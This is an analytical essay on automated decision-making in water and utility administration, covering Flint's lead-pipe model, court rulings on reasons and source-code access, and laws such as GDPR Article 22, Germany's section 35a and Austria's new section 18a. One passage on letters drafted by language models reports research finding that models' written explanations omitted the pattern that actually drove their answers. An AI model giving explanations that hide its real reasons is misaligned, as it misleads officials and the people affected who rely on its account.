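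In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe a statistical model they built to estimate how likely each home in Flint was to have a dangerous water line. They used the estimates to recommend which homes to inspect and which lines to replace. The data were sparse at first, because crews had dug at only 36 homes by March 2016. The researchers asked for cheaper inspections across the city, using jets of water to expose the pipes, and then fed each result back into the model. According to *How Machine Learning Found Flint's Lead Pipes*, a page from BlueConduit, the company that grew out of the project, the best predictors were a home's age, value and location.

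The records suggested that 10% to 20% of Flint's service lines were lead. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* reports that the model estimated the share at about 40%. During 2017, the share of digs that found a line to replace rose above 80%.

Residents and campaign groups, including NRDC, sued the city of Flint and the state of Michigan. Under a settlement that a federal court approved in March 2017, Flint had to replace lead and galvanised steel water lines at at least 18,000 homes within about three years, at no cost to residents. The state had to provide up to $97 million.

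In 2018 the city hired the engineering firm AECOM to coordinate the work and stopped using the model, which the researchers had provided for free. By mid-December crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567 of them (15%), according to figures from *The Atlantic* quoted in WaterWorld's *Lead Pipes and Machine Learning*.

Accounts of why the city dropped the model differ. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes' dangerous lead pipes* says the reasons are unknown and puts the contract at $5 million. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, said in a court declaration that he had emailed AECOM many times and received no answer. According to WIRED, AECOM's project lead told the city council that the researchers had offered only a "heat map" of likely locations. Karen Weaver, then the mayor, said residents were frustrated when crews inspected their neighbours'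 homes but not their own. Under political pressure, the city began digging at every house on chosen blocks.

The residents had good reasons for wanting this. If the model gives 1,000 homes a 5% chance of having lead pipes, about 50 of them have lead, and the families in those homes would wait longest because the other 950 do not. Officials had already wrongly reassured people about their water, so those people could hardly be expected to accept another reassurance from a computer. A resident who saw crews replace the pipe next door also could not tell by looking why hers had to wait.

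Departing from the model also wasted many digs. Crews found 1,567 lead pipes in 10,531 digs, a hit rate of 15%. At a hit rate of 80%, finding that many would have taken about 1,960 digs, some 8,600 fewer. This comparison overstates the loss, because lead pipes become harder to find as crews remove them. No model could have kept up 80% for 10,531 digs, which would have meant finding more than 8,400 lead pipes in one year. New Pittsburgh Courier's *Flint's water crisis nears a technical end* gives a total of 11,000 for the whole programme. Still, 15% was far below even the 40% that the model had estimated for the city as a whole.

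Water Online (2019) quotes Arthur Woodson, a resident who, like researchers, supported the model. He told a council meeting that the city should have been using it, and also complained, "Not one time have we been able to speak to AECOM." The city returned to the model in 2019. In March of that year, the court approved a revised settlement that required Flint to use the model's predictions to decide which homes to excavate first.

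By mid-2025, about 2,500 homes remained uninspected because the residents had refused or not replied. Crews had inspected the pipes of nearly every home whose residents allowed it, so many of the 2018 digs that found copper would have been needed eventually. But doing them so early made families with lead pipes wait longer.

The residents' demand and the model were easier to reconcile than they seemed in 2018. The city could have promised every household an inspection by a fixed date and used the model only to set the order. It could have published that order and let people correct it, for instance with a plumber's report of a lead pipe in the basement. Residents could also have helped decide whether homes with small children should come first, a question the model's output did not address.

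## Giving reasons that a court can check

Residents of Flint could see that crews had skipped their houses, but didn't know why. People affected by a decision made with software often ask why, and the question can mean several things. Suppose a water authority refuses to renew a farmer's licence to take water from a river, partly because a model forecasts low flows.

| What she might be asking | A possible answer |
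|---|---|
| How does the model work? | It learned to estimate summer flow from 30 years of rainfall and river records. |
| Why did it produce this forecast? | The winter was dry and two farms upstream are pumping more. |
| Why did the authority refuse? | A 20% risk to the salmon outweighs her crop, and no licence condition would reduce it enough. |
| Was the refusal lawful? | That depends on the statute, the evidence and whether the authority considered her reply. |

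An authority fulfils its legal duty to give reasons only by explaining why it refused an application. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, for example, requires the authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that led to its decision. If the authority had discretion, it should also state the considerations it started from. Even a perfect account of the model would leave out these considerations, because river records contain no reason why salmon should count for more than a crop.

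The authority's reason still depends on the forecast. If the model included a pump that closed last year, the 20% is wrong and the refusal loses its main support. The farmer therefore needs to know enough about the model to find such a mistake. A reason can also be clear and honest but unlawful, for example that she had criticised the authority in the press.

In a bound decision, most of these questions have nearly the same answer. If the law gives a discount to every household below a certain income, the reason for the decision is the program's rule and the household's income.

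### Assumptions that others can challenge

AERIUS is Dutch government software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas. Under a national programme that began in 2015, provinces relied on its results when granting permits. An environmental group challenged several livestock farm permits in Noord-Brabant before the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court.

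In May 2017 the court said that such software can be a black box to the people affected, which puts them at a disadvantage against the authorities in a legal dispute. It required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations in full, in good time and without being asked. Objectors had to be able to examine these, or have an expert do so, and give reasons for disputing them.

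This standard is practical because an objector rarely needs to understand the whole program. For example, such a calculation assumes that a cow in a certain type of barn gives off a certain amount of ammonia. An objector who can show that the real figure is twice as high has undermined the permit without reading any code.

The Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in 2018 to automated home valuations used for tax. The case is relevant to water services because Dutch water boards base part of their charges to building owners on these valuations.

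But disclosure could not make the nitrogen permits lawful. In 2019, after a ruling from the CJEU, the Council of State held that the programme broke EU nature law and that authorities could not base permits on it, because it counted on uncertain future benefits from conservation measures.

The standard is also harder to apply to machine learning. People chose the assumptions in AERIUS and could write them down. People also make a few choices about a black-box model, such as which years of data to train it on, but nobody chooses the rule it learns. An authority could publish the training data and error rates, but these would help an expert more than a farmer.

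### An explanation the person can use

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what a person can learn about an individual automated result. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, did not want to reveal what it considered trade secrets.

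The court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see. Austria could not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret was involved.

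If a utility's software refuses a household a payment plan, the utility might explain that the household would have qualified with one missed payment instead of three. The household can check and dispute that explanation. But several such explanations can be true at once. The household might also have qualified at a different address, and a utility that chooses which explanation to send will probably not choose that one.

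The judgment concerns a right to an explanation of automated processing, so it doesn't oblige anyone to justify the outcome. The household learns what changed its result, but not why three missed payments should matter. The right also covers only personal data. Sales (2025) points out in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that data protection law therefore gives companies and charities no remedy. A factory that loses its discharge permit would have to rely on administrative law.

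### The code behind an electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable consumers a discount on their electricity bills, intended for about 5 million households according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026). Electricity suppliers enter each applicant's details into BOSCO, a government program that reports whether the applicant qualifies. Suppliers have to follow the result, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). BOSCO gives a reason only if it could not carry out the check. Rejected applicants can complain to the consumer services, but they have to do so without knowing which condition they failed.

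Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public bodies, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. It said that BOSCO wrongly turned down widows and demanded from large families a form of consent that the rules did not require. Spain's transparency council gave Civio access to the technical specification and the test results, but not to the code.

Two courts upheld the refusal. The second reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool, because the lawfulness of a decision depends on the decision itself and not on the software used to reach it. It also accepted an official's evidence that attackers could study the code for weaknesses, then get into tax and disability records or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

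In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio the code for BOSCO. The court accepted that copyright protects the program, but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to reward investment, which matters much less when the state writes a program for its own public task. The government could also require Civio to keep the code confidential. Every disclosure of code carries some security risk, so if that risk were reason enough to refuse, no code could ever be disclosed. The judges added that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

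In Spain, the duty to give reasons covers automated decisions, and the court also said that the reasons for such a decision are in the parameters written into the code. A description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because Civio could compare the program exactly with the legal conditions only if it had the code. An error in the program is also worse than a clerk's mistake because it recurs in every similar case.

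This reasoning is convincing for a program that translates legal conditions into code. If BOSCO requires a consent that the regulation does not, it in effect changes the regulation for every large family in the country. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) goes further, arguing that public algorithms should meet the same standards of transparency as regulations because they determine decisions in advance.

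The court held that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, and it relied on the facts that BOSCO affects social rights, gives no reasons and belongs to the state. Civio (2025) therefore reads too much into the ruling in believing that it now applies to any algorithm public administrations use that affects citizens. A utility that licenses a vendor's software could make a stronger copyright argument.

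The case was about access to information, so no applicant won her discount. A rejected widow would learn more from one sentence stating which condition she failed than from the entire code, and she could use that sentence to contest her refusal. The code would let an expert find errors that affect everyone. Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

The code of a learned model would reveal much less. In *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* (2026), Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, describes deep learning as relatively opaque. The code of such a model mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, so nobody could compare it line by line with a regulation.

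### A water tariff with a published formula

Nantes Métropole, the authority responsible for water in and around the French city of Nantes, published the algorithm for its social water tariff without a court ordering it to. The tariff is meant to keep a household's water bill from exceeding 3% of its income. If the aid covers the whole excess, a household with an income of €12,000 a year and a bill of €420 could work out for itself that it should receive €60, because 3% of its income is €360.

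French law has encouraged openness about algorithmic decisions since 2016. Larger public bodies must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for decisions about individuals. Anyone who receives such a decision can also ask which data and parameters the authority used in their case, how it weighted the parameters, and how much the algorithm contributed to the outcome.

BOSCO and the Nantes tariff serve much the same purpose, and secrecy seems to have little value in either case. A household that knows the limit is 3% still can't cheat without lying about its income. Publication could be riskier for software that selects factories to inspect, since a factory that knew the criteria could avoid inspection.

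A published formula doesn't help if the data are wrong. A household whose income has just fallen also needs to see the figure the authority used, and to know that the authority is actually running the published version of the formula. The elected councillors who chose the 3% have to give the reason for it, because the formula cannot justify it.

### Where judicial review copes

Courts can often find a fault in an automated system without looking inside a model. In his August 2025 lecture, Sales gives two British examples from 2020. One of them, *Johnson*, was about a welfare benefit that falls as a person's earnings rise. The rules counted the wages received in each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the system could count two months' wages in one period, and the claimant's benefit dropped sharply.

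The government argued that automatic calculation for millions of people needed simple inputs. The Court of Appeal still found the arrangement irrational, meaning no reasonable decision-maker could have justified it. A utility that measured income month by month for its social tariff could make the same mistake.

In *Bridges*, police in South Wales had used live facial recognition in public places. The Court of Appeal held that they had breached their legal duty to consider the need to eliminate discrimination, because they had never satisfied themselves that the software had no unacceptable racial bias. The manufacturer's wish to keep details confidential did not excuse this failure. The court did not have to find that the software was biased, which would have been much harder.

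Sales takes both cases as evidence that judicial review can test automated decisions rigorously. It did in these two, but neither court had to work out what a model had learned. In *Johnson* the rule was printed in the regulations, and in *Bridges* the police had failed to ask whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

### Where it struggles

A court reviewing the refusal of a water licence has to know whether the authority took an irrelevant factor into account. This is difficult if a model has learned from past refusals to give lower scores to applicants from one district, because the official who relies on the score would not know that the district had affected it.

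In his November lecture, Sales suggests that courts reviewing the official's use of the model should examine whether each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how accurate the system is in live use. They should also consider how important the factors outside the model are, and how certain it is that the inputs cause what the model predicts. These are good questions, and the district would fail the first. But a court can answer them only with evidence that the farmer doesn't have.

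Challenging the decision as irrational does not help her much either. English courts ask whether a decision is within the range of reasonable responses, so they would reject a model's decision to let a river run dry to water a golf course. If the refusal looks plausible but rests on a false pattern, the court is likely to uphold it.

Court procedure also makes it harder for a claimant to challenge an automated decision. English judicial review relies on written evidence, with little disclosure of documents and few experts. A claimant must normally apply within three months, and Sales thinks it may be very difficult to build a case against an opaque system in that time. He wants courts to extend the deadline more readily, hear experts in person and protect trade secrets by restricting who may see them. He would also prefer authorities to disclose how a system works before a claim begins.

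Sales's most useful proposal on the burden of proof is that an authority might have to explain how its system works and what results it produces if there are signs of a systemic fault. This seems fair because the authority has the records of every refusal, while a farmer knows only about his own. But Sales also warns against asking judges to use statistics to decide whether a system creates too great a risk of unfairness.

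For now these are mostly proposals by one senior judge. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although a statute or fairness can require them. If a court finds that a model has produced unlawful refusals for years, it has to decide what happens to the old cases. Sales expects that courts may need orders that give an authority time to repair a generally effective system instead of scrapping it.

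### Reasons made up afterwards

People can also be wrong about why they made a decision. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they gave reasons such as quality, and none of them mentioned its position. An official who refuses a licence may likewise decide on instinct and settle on a reason, such as harm to salmon, afterwards. If so, it may seem unfair to demand more from software.

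A stated reason may not describe what went on in the official's head, but its legal purpose is to commit the authority. If an authority refuses a farmer permission to pump water because no condition would protect the salmon, she can offer to fill a storage pond in winter and stop pumping in July. If her plan works, the reason for the refusal no longer holds. The next applicant can quote the same reason and ask for the same treatment.

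Court review of reasons works only if the authority cannot easily change them later. English courts ordinarily don't let an authority that had to give reasons replace them afterwards, and Sales thinks the same caution should apply to automated decisions. He would be somewhat more willing to accept later reasons where a system cannot produce them immediately, but only after careful scrutiny. German law is more lenient and lets an authority add to the considerations behind a discretionary decision during the court case.

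An authority can later rerun the same version of a model on stored inputs to show how it reached 20% without inventing a new reason, but it would be inventing one if it told the court that its real concern was the neighbour's well.

Holding an official to her stated reasons does not expose every bad motive. If she dislikes the farmer, she can still say she is protecting fish, and that reason will stand if the facts support it. Notes and emails from the time, or a log of which model results she looked at, may reveal more.

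An explanation of a model's output does not bind the authority as a reason would until someone with the power to decide adopts it. A printout may accurately show that soil moisture contributed 0.3 to a score, but unless a decision-maker has adopted that as a reason, the authority does not lose its case if soil moisture turns out to be a poor ground for refusing a licence.

### Reasons drafted by a language model

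Officials can now ask a large language model to write the letter explaining a decision. If the official has already decided and noted her reasons, such as that the river is too low and the storage pond too small, the model is only used to put those reasons into prose. The letter still states her grounds, and the law has never required officials to write such letters themselves.

A problem arises when the official gives the model only the outcome and has it draft the letter. The model will justify refusing the licence as fluently as it would have justified renewing it. German law requires the authority to state the grounds that led to its decision, and these can hardly include an argument the official first read after deciding. If she adopts the letter, it still binds the authority, so the farmer could challenge the refusal if the letter cited a fish survey that does not exist.

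If the model also recommended the outcome, the letter it writes may not give the real reason for the recommendation. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models leaned towards answering "A" when every sample question in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned this pattern. Today's models are far more capable, but a persuasive explanation is still poor evidence of what produced an answer.

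An authority could reduce these problems by having the official write a few lines recording the outcome and her decisive grounds before the model drafts anything. She would then edit the model's draft, deleting every argument she does not agree with and checking every fact she keeps. The authority should store her notes with the draft and the final letter. A court could then see which grounds were hers, although the notes would be little evidence of her own reasoning if she had copied the model's recommendation into them.

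## Laws that limit fully automated decisions

An official can still make the decision when a language model drafts the letter, but several countries have legislated on whether software may issue a decision without anyone judging the individual case. Some laws prohibit automating certain types of decision, usually those involving discretion, and others require a person to decide. Data protection law gives individuals rights against automated decisions. A few recent laws allow automation widely but attach conditions.

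These limits can overlap. A German utility that automates decisions about household discounts may have to comply with both a procedure act and European data protection law.

### Decisions that leave the authority no choice

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows automatic equipment to issue an entire decision if a legal provision permits this and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation", according to the text reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 35a VwVfG*. The Bundestag amended other parts of the act in May 2026, such as its rules on electronic communication, but the amendments in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) do not change section 35a.

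The section doesn't authorise any automated decision by itself. A more specific law has to do that. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that the legislature therefore chooses the suitable procedures instead of the administration. Lawmakers have rarely passed such laws, and the main examples cover broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

A permit to take water from a river fails the section 35a test because the authority has management discretion. Mandatory refusals are harder to classify because they are bound decisions, and the Munich court allowed the authority no margin of appreciation. Read literally, section 35a would therefore let a statute authorise software to issue these refusals and pass all other applications to officials. This would be odd, because predicting whether a well will contaminate drinking water is one of the hardest parts of the procedure.

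Some German scholars would avoid such results by also excluding decisions that depend on vague terms, such as "prevailing public interest", even if the law then fixes the outcome. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the section's legislative history does not support this reading.

The scholars' list of decisions unsuitable for full automation includes those that balance interests, those that need third parties to take part, and those on which another authority must give its opinion. An ordinary sewage bill fits none of these categories, but a river permit could fit all of them, because the authority weighs competing uses, neighbours may have a right to take part, and a water management office may have to advise.

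Software might still be able to make a few decisions that are formally discretionary. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat it as a borderline case when an authority's internal rules commit it to using its discretion in a particular way. For instance, an authority might always waive the reminder fee for a customer's first late payment. Automation may also be lawful when only one lawful option remains. This is less useful for water permits, because someone must first establish that there is no alternative, which usually takes most of the work the software was meant to save.

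The German test is fairly easy to apply, but its result doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If an authority has real discretion over whether to waive a €5 reminder fee, it cannot leave that decision to software. Yet it could use software to order a household to connect to the sewer, at a cost of several thousand euros, if the law left the authority no choice and a legal provision allowed automation.

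Section 35a also does not cover most water decisions, because state and municipal bodies make them under state law. Seven states, including Baden-Württemberg and Hesse, have an identical rule, but Bavaria does not. State laws on water and sewage charges often borrow procedures from the tax code, whose own rule for tax assessments allows full automation unless something about the case gives a reason to involve an official. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find this wording more adaptable, because the range of suitable cases can grow as technology improves.

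### What a breach means in Germany

If an authority automates a decision without the necessary legal basis, German scholars tend to consider the decision unlawful but not void. An unlawful decision stands unless someone challenges it in time, while a void one never has any legal effect.

Scholars classify the lack of a legal basis for automating a decision as a procedural error, which a court may disregard if it clearly did not affect the outcome. A household whose sewage charge was correct might therefore gain nothing by proving that no law allowed software to issue the bill. The authority cannot repair the error afterwards and has to start new proceedings to replace the automated decision with a human one.

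The consequences can be more serious if the decision required discretion. Such a decision also has a substantive flaw, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that it may be void. This could hurt whoever benefited from it. For example, a factory with a void discharge permit would have been polluting the river without permission, even though it relied on an official document.

### South Korea's similar rule

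Article 20 of South Korea's 2021 General Act on Public Administration closely resembles Germany's section 35a. An authority may issue decisions through a "fully automated system", expressly including one that uses AI, if an act of parliament provides for it and the authority has no discretion. The requirement for an act of parliament is stricter than the German rule, which accepts any "legal provision", including a regulation and probably a municipal by-law.

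The Korean article doesn't mention a margin of appreciation, so in theory software could apply a vague condition as long as the law fixed the consequence. In practice the difference may be small, because Korean courts often treat room to judge a vague condition as a kind of discretion.

Korea's data protection law lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them, but it exempts decisions under Article 20. A household that receives an automated water charge from a public authority must rely on the ordinary means of challenging official decisions.

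### Decisions that a person has to take

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows public administrations to use AI only in an "instrumental and supporting" role, whether a decision is discretionary or bound. A person keeps the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for the decision. Authorities must also keep their use of AI traceable and let people find out how the AI works.

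For AI, this is stricter than the position that Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, took in 2019 in cases about an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. The court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, as long as people could learn how the algorithms worked and an official could check and correct the results.

But Article 14 covers only AI, which the law defines in the same way as the EU AI Act. A program that only follows rules that people wrote generally falls outside this definition. Since 2021, low-income households in Italy have received a discount on their water bills without having to apply. If software grants this discount by comparing a household's official income indicator with a fixed limit, Article 14 probably doesn't require an official to review each case. It would require that review if a learned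 model estimated which households were in need.

Article 14 sets no penalty of its own. Under Italy's general rules, a court can annul a decision that breaks the law, but it will not annul a bound decision over a procedural fault if the outcome could not have been different.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision only when the consequences are serious. It is a government policy, not a statute, and it binds most federal departments. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level, from I to IV. The level depends on how much decisions could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, or an ecosystem, and on whether the effects are easy to reverse. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but not at levels III and IV.

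Provinces and municipalities make most decisions about water in Canada, so the directive matters mainly as a model. A small discount would probably be at level I, while a permit that could dry out a wetland would be at level III or IV. The level seems a better measure of the stakes than whether the authority has discretion. The weakness is that departments assess their own systems and have a reason to prefer low scores, because higher levels bring more duties.

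### Rights that depend on personal data

Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the *SCHUFA* case, gives people a right not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents to it.

A utility that relies on a contract or consent to justify a fully automated decision must at least let the customer ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to face these decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to list the cases in which they are allowed. The exceptions for contracts, consent and legal authorisation would remain.

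Article 22 applies only if a decision concerns a particular person and is based on processing that person's data. A by-law that sets the price of a cubic metre of water is a general rule based on the municipality's costs and expected consumption. It affects everyone in town but isn't a decision about any one of them, so Article 22 doesn't apply to the price even if an optimiser recommends it. The article can apply to a household's bill, because software uses personal data when it multiplies the household's consumption by that price.

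Article 22 of the GDPR often does not cover decisions on river permits, because the applicant is a company or a municipality and the GDPR protects only human beings. A farmer who applies in her own name may have rights that a limited company lacks, even if the authority relied on the same model to refuse both. Anglers and villagers downstream may have no rights under Article 22, because the authority addresses its decision to the applicant, and a model can calculate how much water to leave in the river from flow records and crop areas without any information about the people downstream.

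The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 less restrictive provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Organisations may now take significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" in most circumstances if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person affected about the decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

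A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, including health data. Unless the person gives explicit consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or based on a law, and the use of the data must serve a substantial public interest.

This distinction affects WaterSure, a scheme that caps the water bills of some metered households in England. To qualify, a household must receive certain benefits and either have at least three children at home or include someone whose medical condition requires a lot of water. A company could fairly freely let software approve large families, but it would need a stronger legal basis to let software decide on households that apply on medical grounds.

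The British rules don't settle whether an authority has the power to let software decide. England and Wales have no general statute on this, and Parliament would still have to pass any statute that followed from the Law Commission's current programme.

### Bavaria's broader permission

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness". The act also requires suitable control and legal protection measures for AI, in addition to the non-digital advice and hearings that authorities must offer. It contains neither of the limits in section 35a, but European data protection law still applies.

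If the Christmas tree grower near Munich applied for his well today, Article 5(2) would not expressly forbid the district office from letting software decide. But the office would still have to use its discretion properly. A program would probably produce unlawful decisions if it refused every new well within two kilometres of a drinking water source without considering whether the applicant had another supply or whether permit conditions could prevent the harm. The Bavarian rule may therefore change less for river permits than its wording suggests. It matters more for decisions that involve only a little discretion, such as whether to let a household pay a sewage bill in three instalments.

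### Austria's section 18a

Austria has recently adopted a more detailed law. The government's bill of June 2026, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, adds section 18a to the general act on administrative procedure. Written decisions no longer need a human's approval under this section if they fall in subject areas that an ordinance or another law names.

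The highest authority responsible for a subject can issue the ordinance. If it hasn't done so, the authority that takes the decisions can name the subject areas itself. In matters that a municipality runs independently, the highest authority can be the municipal council, according to the notes the Austrian Parliament published with the bill. A council could, for instance, name orders that require new houses near a water main to connect to it. This matters less for ordinary water charges, because the tax procedure code covers them and already allows automated notices.

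A subject area can be automated only if its facts, its legal questions and the state of technology make it suitable. The authority must also keep a determining influence on the process, as the constitution requires. To ensure this, the bill requires at least a sufficiently traceable system, a documented test phase, the ability to intervene and continuing checks. Each decision must carry the authority's electronic signature and a note that it is fully automated. The authority must list the subject areas on its website and can automate only proceedings that start after it has done so.

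According to the notes, a decision is fully automated if software produces its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. This is true even if a clerk typed in the data or officials inspect random samples. If an official thoroughly examines and approves a draft that software wrote, the ordinary rules on human approval apply.

The person affected has two weeks to object. An objection cancels the decision whether or not it was wrong, and an official must then decide. This is a strong remedy for a household that was automatically refused a discount, but it is riskier for one that received €40 and expected €60, because the objection cancels the whole decision, including the €40.

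The consequences of a breach depend on which condition the authority ignored. If no ordinance or other law covers the subject area, or the signature is missing, the decision does not legally exist. If the authority skipped the test phase, the decision is unlawful but takes effect, and it becomes final unless someone objects in time. A missing legal basis is therefore more serious in Austria than in Germany, where such a decision usually stands until someone challenges it.

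The bill also provides a basis for granting benefits without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) names Austria's family allowance as a model. An authority can grant a benefit this way only if another law allows it to start the procedure itself, the procedure has only one party, and the authority can obtain all relevant facts automatically. An income-based water discount could meet these conditions if the authority had lawful access to income data.

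### How the bill changed between March and June

An earlier draft, which the Austrian Parliament published under the same title in March 2026, let people object before software made a decision, and the authority then had to have an official decide instead. The June bill no longer contains this right.

| | March draft | June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting in advance | In the application, or within a week of learning about the proceedings | Not possible |
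| Objecting afterwards | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Naming the subject areas | The highest authority | The highest authority or, if it has not acted, the deciding authority |
| Stopping the software | At any time, with an official taking over | A general ability to intervene |
| Withdrawal by the authority | Six months for unlawful decisions, or three months for any reason, in alternative versions | Two months, for any reason |

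The notes explain that the power to stop the software is weaker because an automated process becomes irreversible at some point. They also say that a plain-language summary should accompany each decision, but the June bill does not require one.

The loss of the advance objection matters most to people who already know their case is unusual. They could have asked for an official at the start under the March draft, but the June bill makes them wait for the automated decision, object to it and then wait again. The shorter withdrawal period, however, helps people who have come to rely on a favourable decision.

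### The dispute over the reform

The drafters wanted to make administration more efficient and were thinking of typical mass procedures, where the law largely determines the result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reports that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The Austrian business chamber (WKÖ, 2026) likewise expects authorities to use the reform mainly for simple, standardised mass procedures, and hopes it will speed them up.

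The fundamental rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) accepts that AI can improve public services but insists that people must keep final responsibility for the state's decisions. It also fears that automated decisions will make the law less predictable for businesses. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar association, objected that the March draft attributed decisions only to an "authority", when a human should bear final responsibility.

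The critics are right that the bill doesn't limit automation to simple mass procedures. The notes describe these only as the clearest case and allow both learned models and some discretion. The demand for a named human is weaker as a constitutional argument, because the Constitutional Court's 1987 ruling does not require an identifiable official. It is still a reasonable political demand, since a large authority can easily spread responsibility so widely that nobody has to answer for a mistake.

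The FPÖ, a right-wing opposition party, called the bill too vague, too broad and possibly unconstitutional (FPÖ, 2026). The 1987 ruling makes the constitutional objection hard to defend for programs with fixed rules. The objection is more plausible for machine learning, because the ruling concerned computers whose results an authority could determine in advance.

Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, complained that nobody could tell the parliamentary committee which AI systems authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them. The Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt und WFA*, the bill's official impact assessment, partly supports this complaint. It describes the bill as compatible with Article 22 of the GDPR, but leaves the assessment of data protection risks until someone names the specific procedures. Any general law leaves some of these details open, but here the authority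 that hopes to save staff time may also be the one that names the procedures.

The Green politician Elisabeth Kittl warned of legal uncertainty, because an authority has two months to withdraw an automated decision. The bill requires the authority to spare acquired rights as far as possible, but if it found a mistake, it could still withdraw the decision after a household had spent its subsidy on a rainwater tank.

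Despite these objections, the National Council approved the bill on 23 September 2026. The three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, voted for it, and FPÖ and the Greens voted against. Parliament's second chamber, the Federal Council, approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The act takes effect at the end of the day it is officially published. After that, an authority can use section 18a only where an ordinance or another law covers the subject area.

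### A river permit, a tariff and a discount

The table compares how the laws would treat three decisions. In the first, a company applies to take water from a river, and the authority has discretion. In the second, a municipality sets a general price for water. In the third, a public authority gives a fixed discount to every household below an income limit. The Canadian row is an analogy, because the directive applies only to federal bodies.

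| Law | River permit | Tariff | Simple discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Software may not decide | Outside the rule | Software may decide if a legal provision allows it |
| South Korea, Article 20 | Software may not decide | Probably outside the rule | Software may decide if an act of parliament allows it |
| Italy, Article 14 | AI may only assist | AI may only assist | AI may only assist; fixed-rule software probably outside the rule |
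| Canada's directive | A person decides at level III or IV | Probably outside the rule | Software may decide at level I or II |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No protection for a company | Outside the rule | Software may decide under an exception, with safeguards |
| UK, 2025 Act | No protection for a company | Outside the rule | Software may decide, with safeguards |
| Bavaria, Article 5(2) | No express ban, but the authority must use its discretion properly | Probably outside the rule | Software may decide, with regular checks |
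| Austria, section 18a | No express ban, but rarely suitable | Outside the rule | Software may decide if an ordinance or another law covers the area; a person decides after an objection |

Most of these laws don't cover the tariff, although it affects more people than the permit or the discount. They deal with decisions in individual cases, and a price for a whole town is a general rule. Customers therefore have to rely on other laws for protection. In Germany, for example, elected councillors must pass the by-law on fees, but section 35a doesn't prevent them from adopting an optimiser's proposal unchanged.

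### Why the lines differ

The laws date from different stages of the technology. German legislators prepared section 35a while modernising tax procedure in 2016, then extended full automation to other fields to keep the country's three procedural codes aligned. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German authorities still mostly use programs with fixed rules, which suit standardised decisions. The Austrian drafters expected authorities to use machine learning as well, so they placed many of their conditions on the system, such as tests and continuing checks, instead of relying only on the type of decision.

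Legislators were also trying to prevent different harms. Data protection law addresses the misuse of information about individuals, so it is largely irrelevant to a company's river permit. Procedure acts deal with the lawful use of public power, so the German parliament was more concerned with whether an authority had a choice to make. The Italian legislature wanted an identifiable person to answer for each decision, which matters just as much when the law leaves no choice.

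Constitutional history and public trust probably matter too. Austria's government could build on the 1987 ruling that accepted decisions by computer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe a deep distrust in Germany of how the state handles personal information. They also quote the line "Man outranks technology and machines" from the 1947 constitution of the city-state of Bremen.

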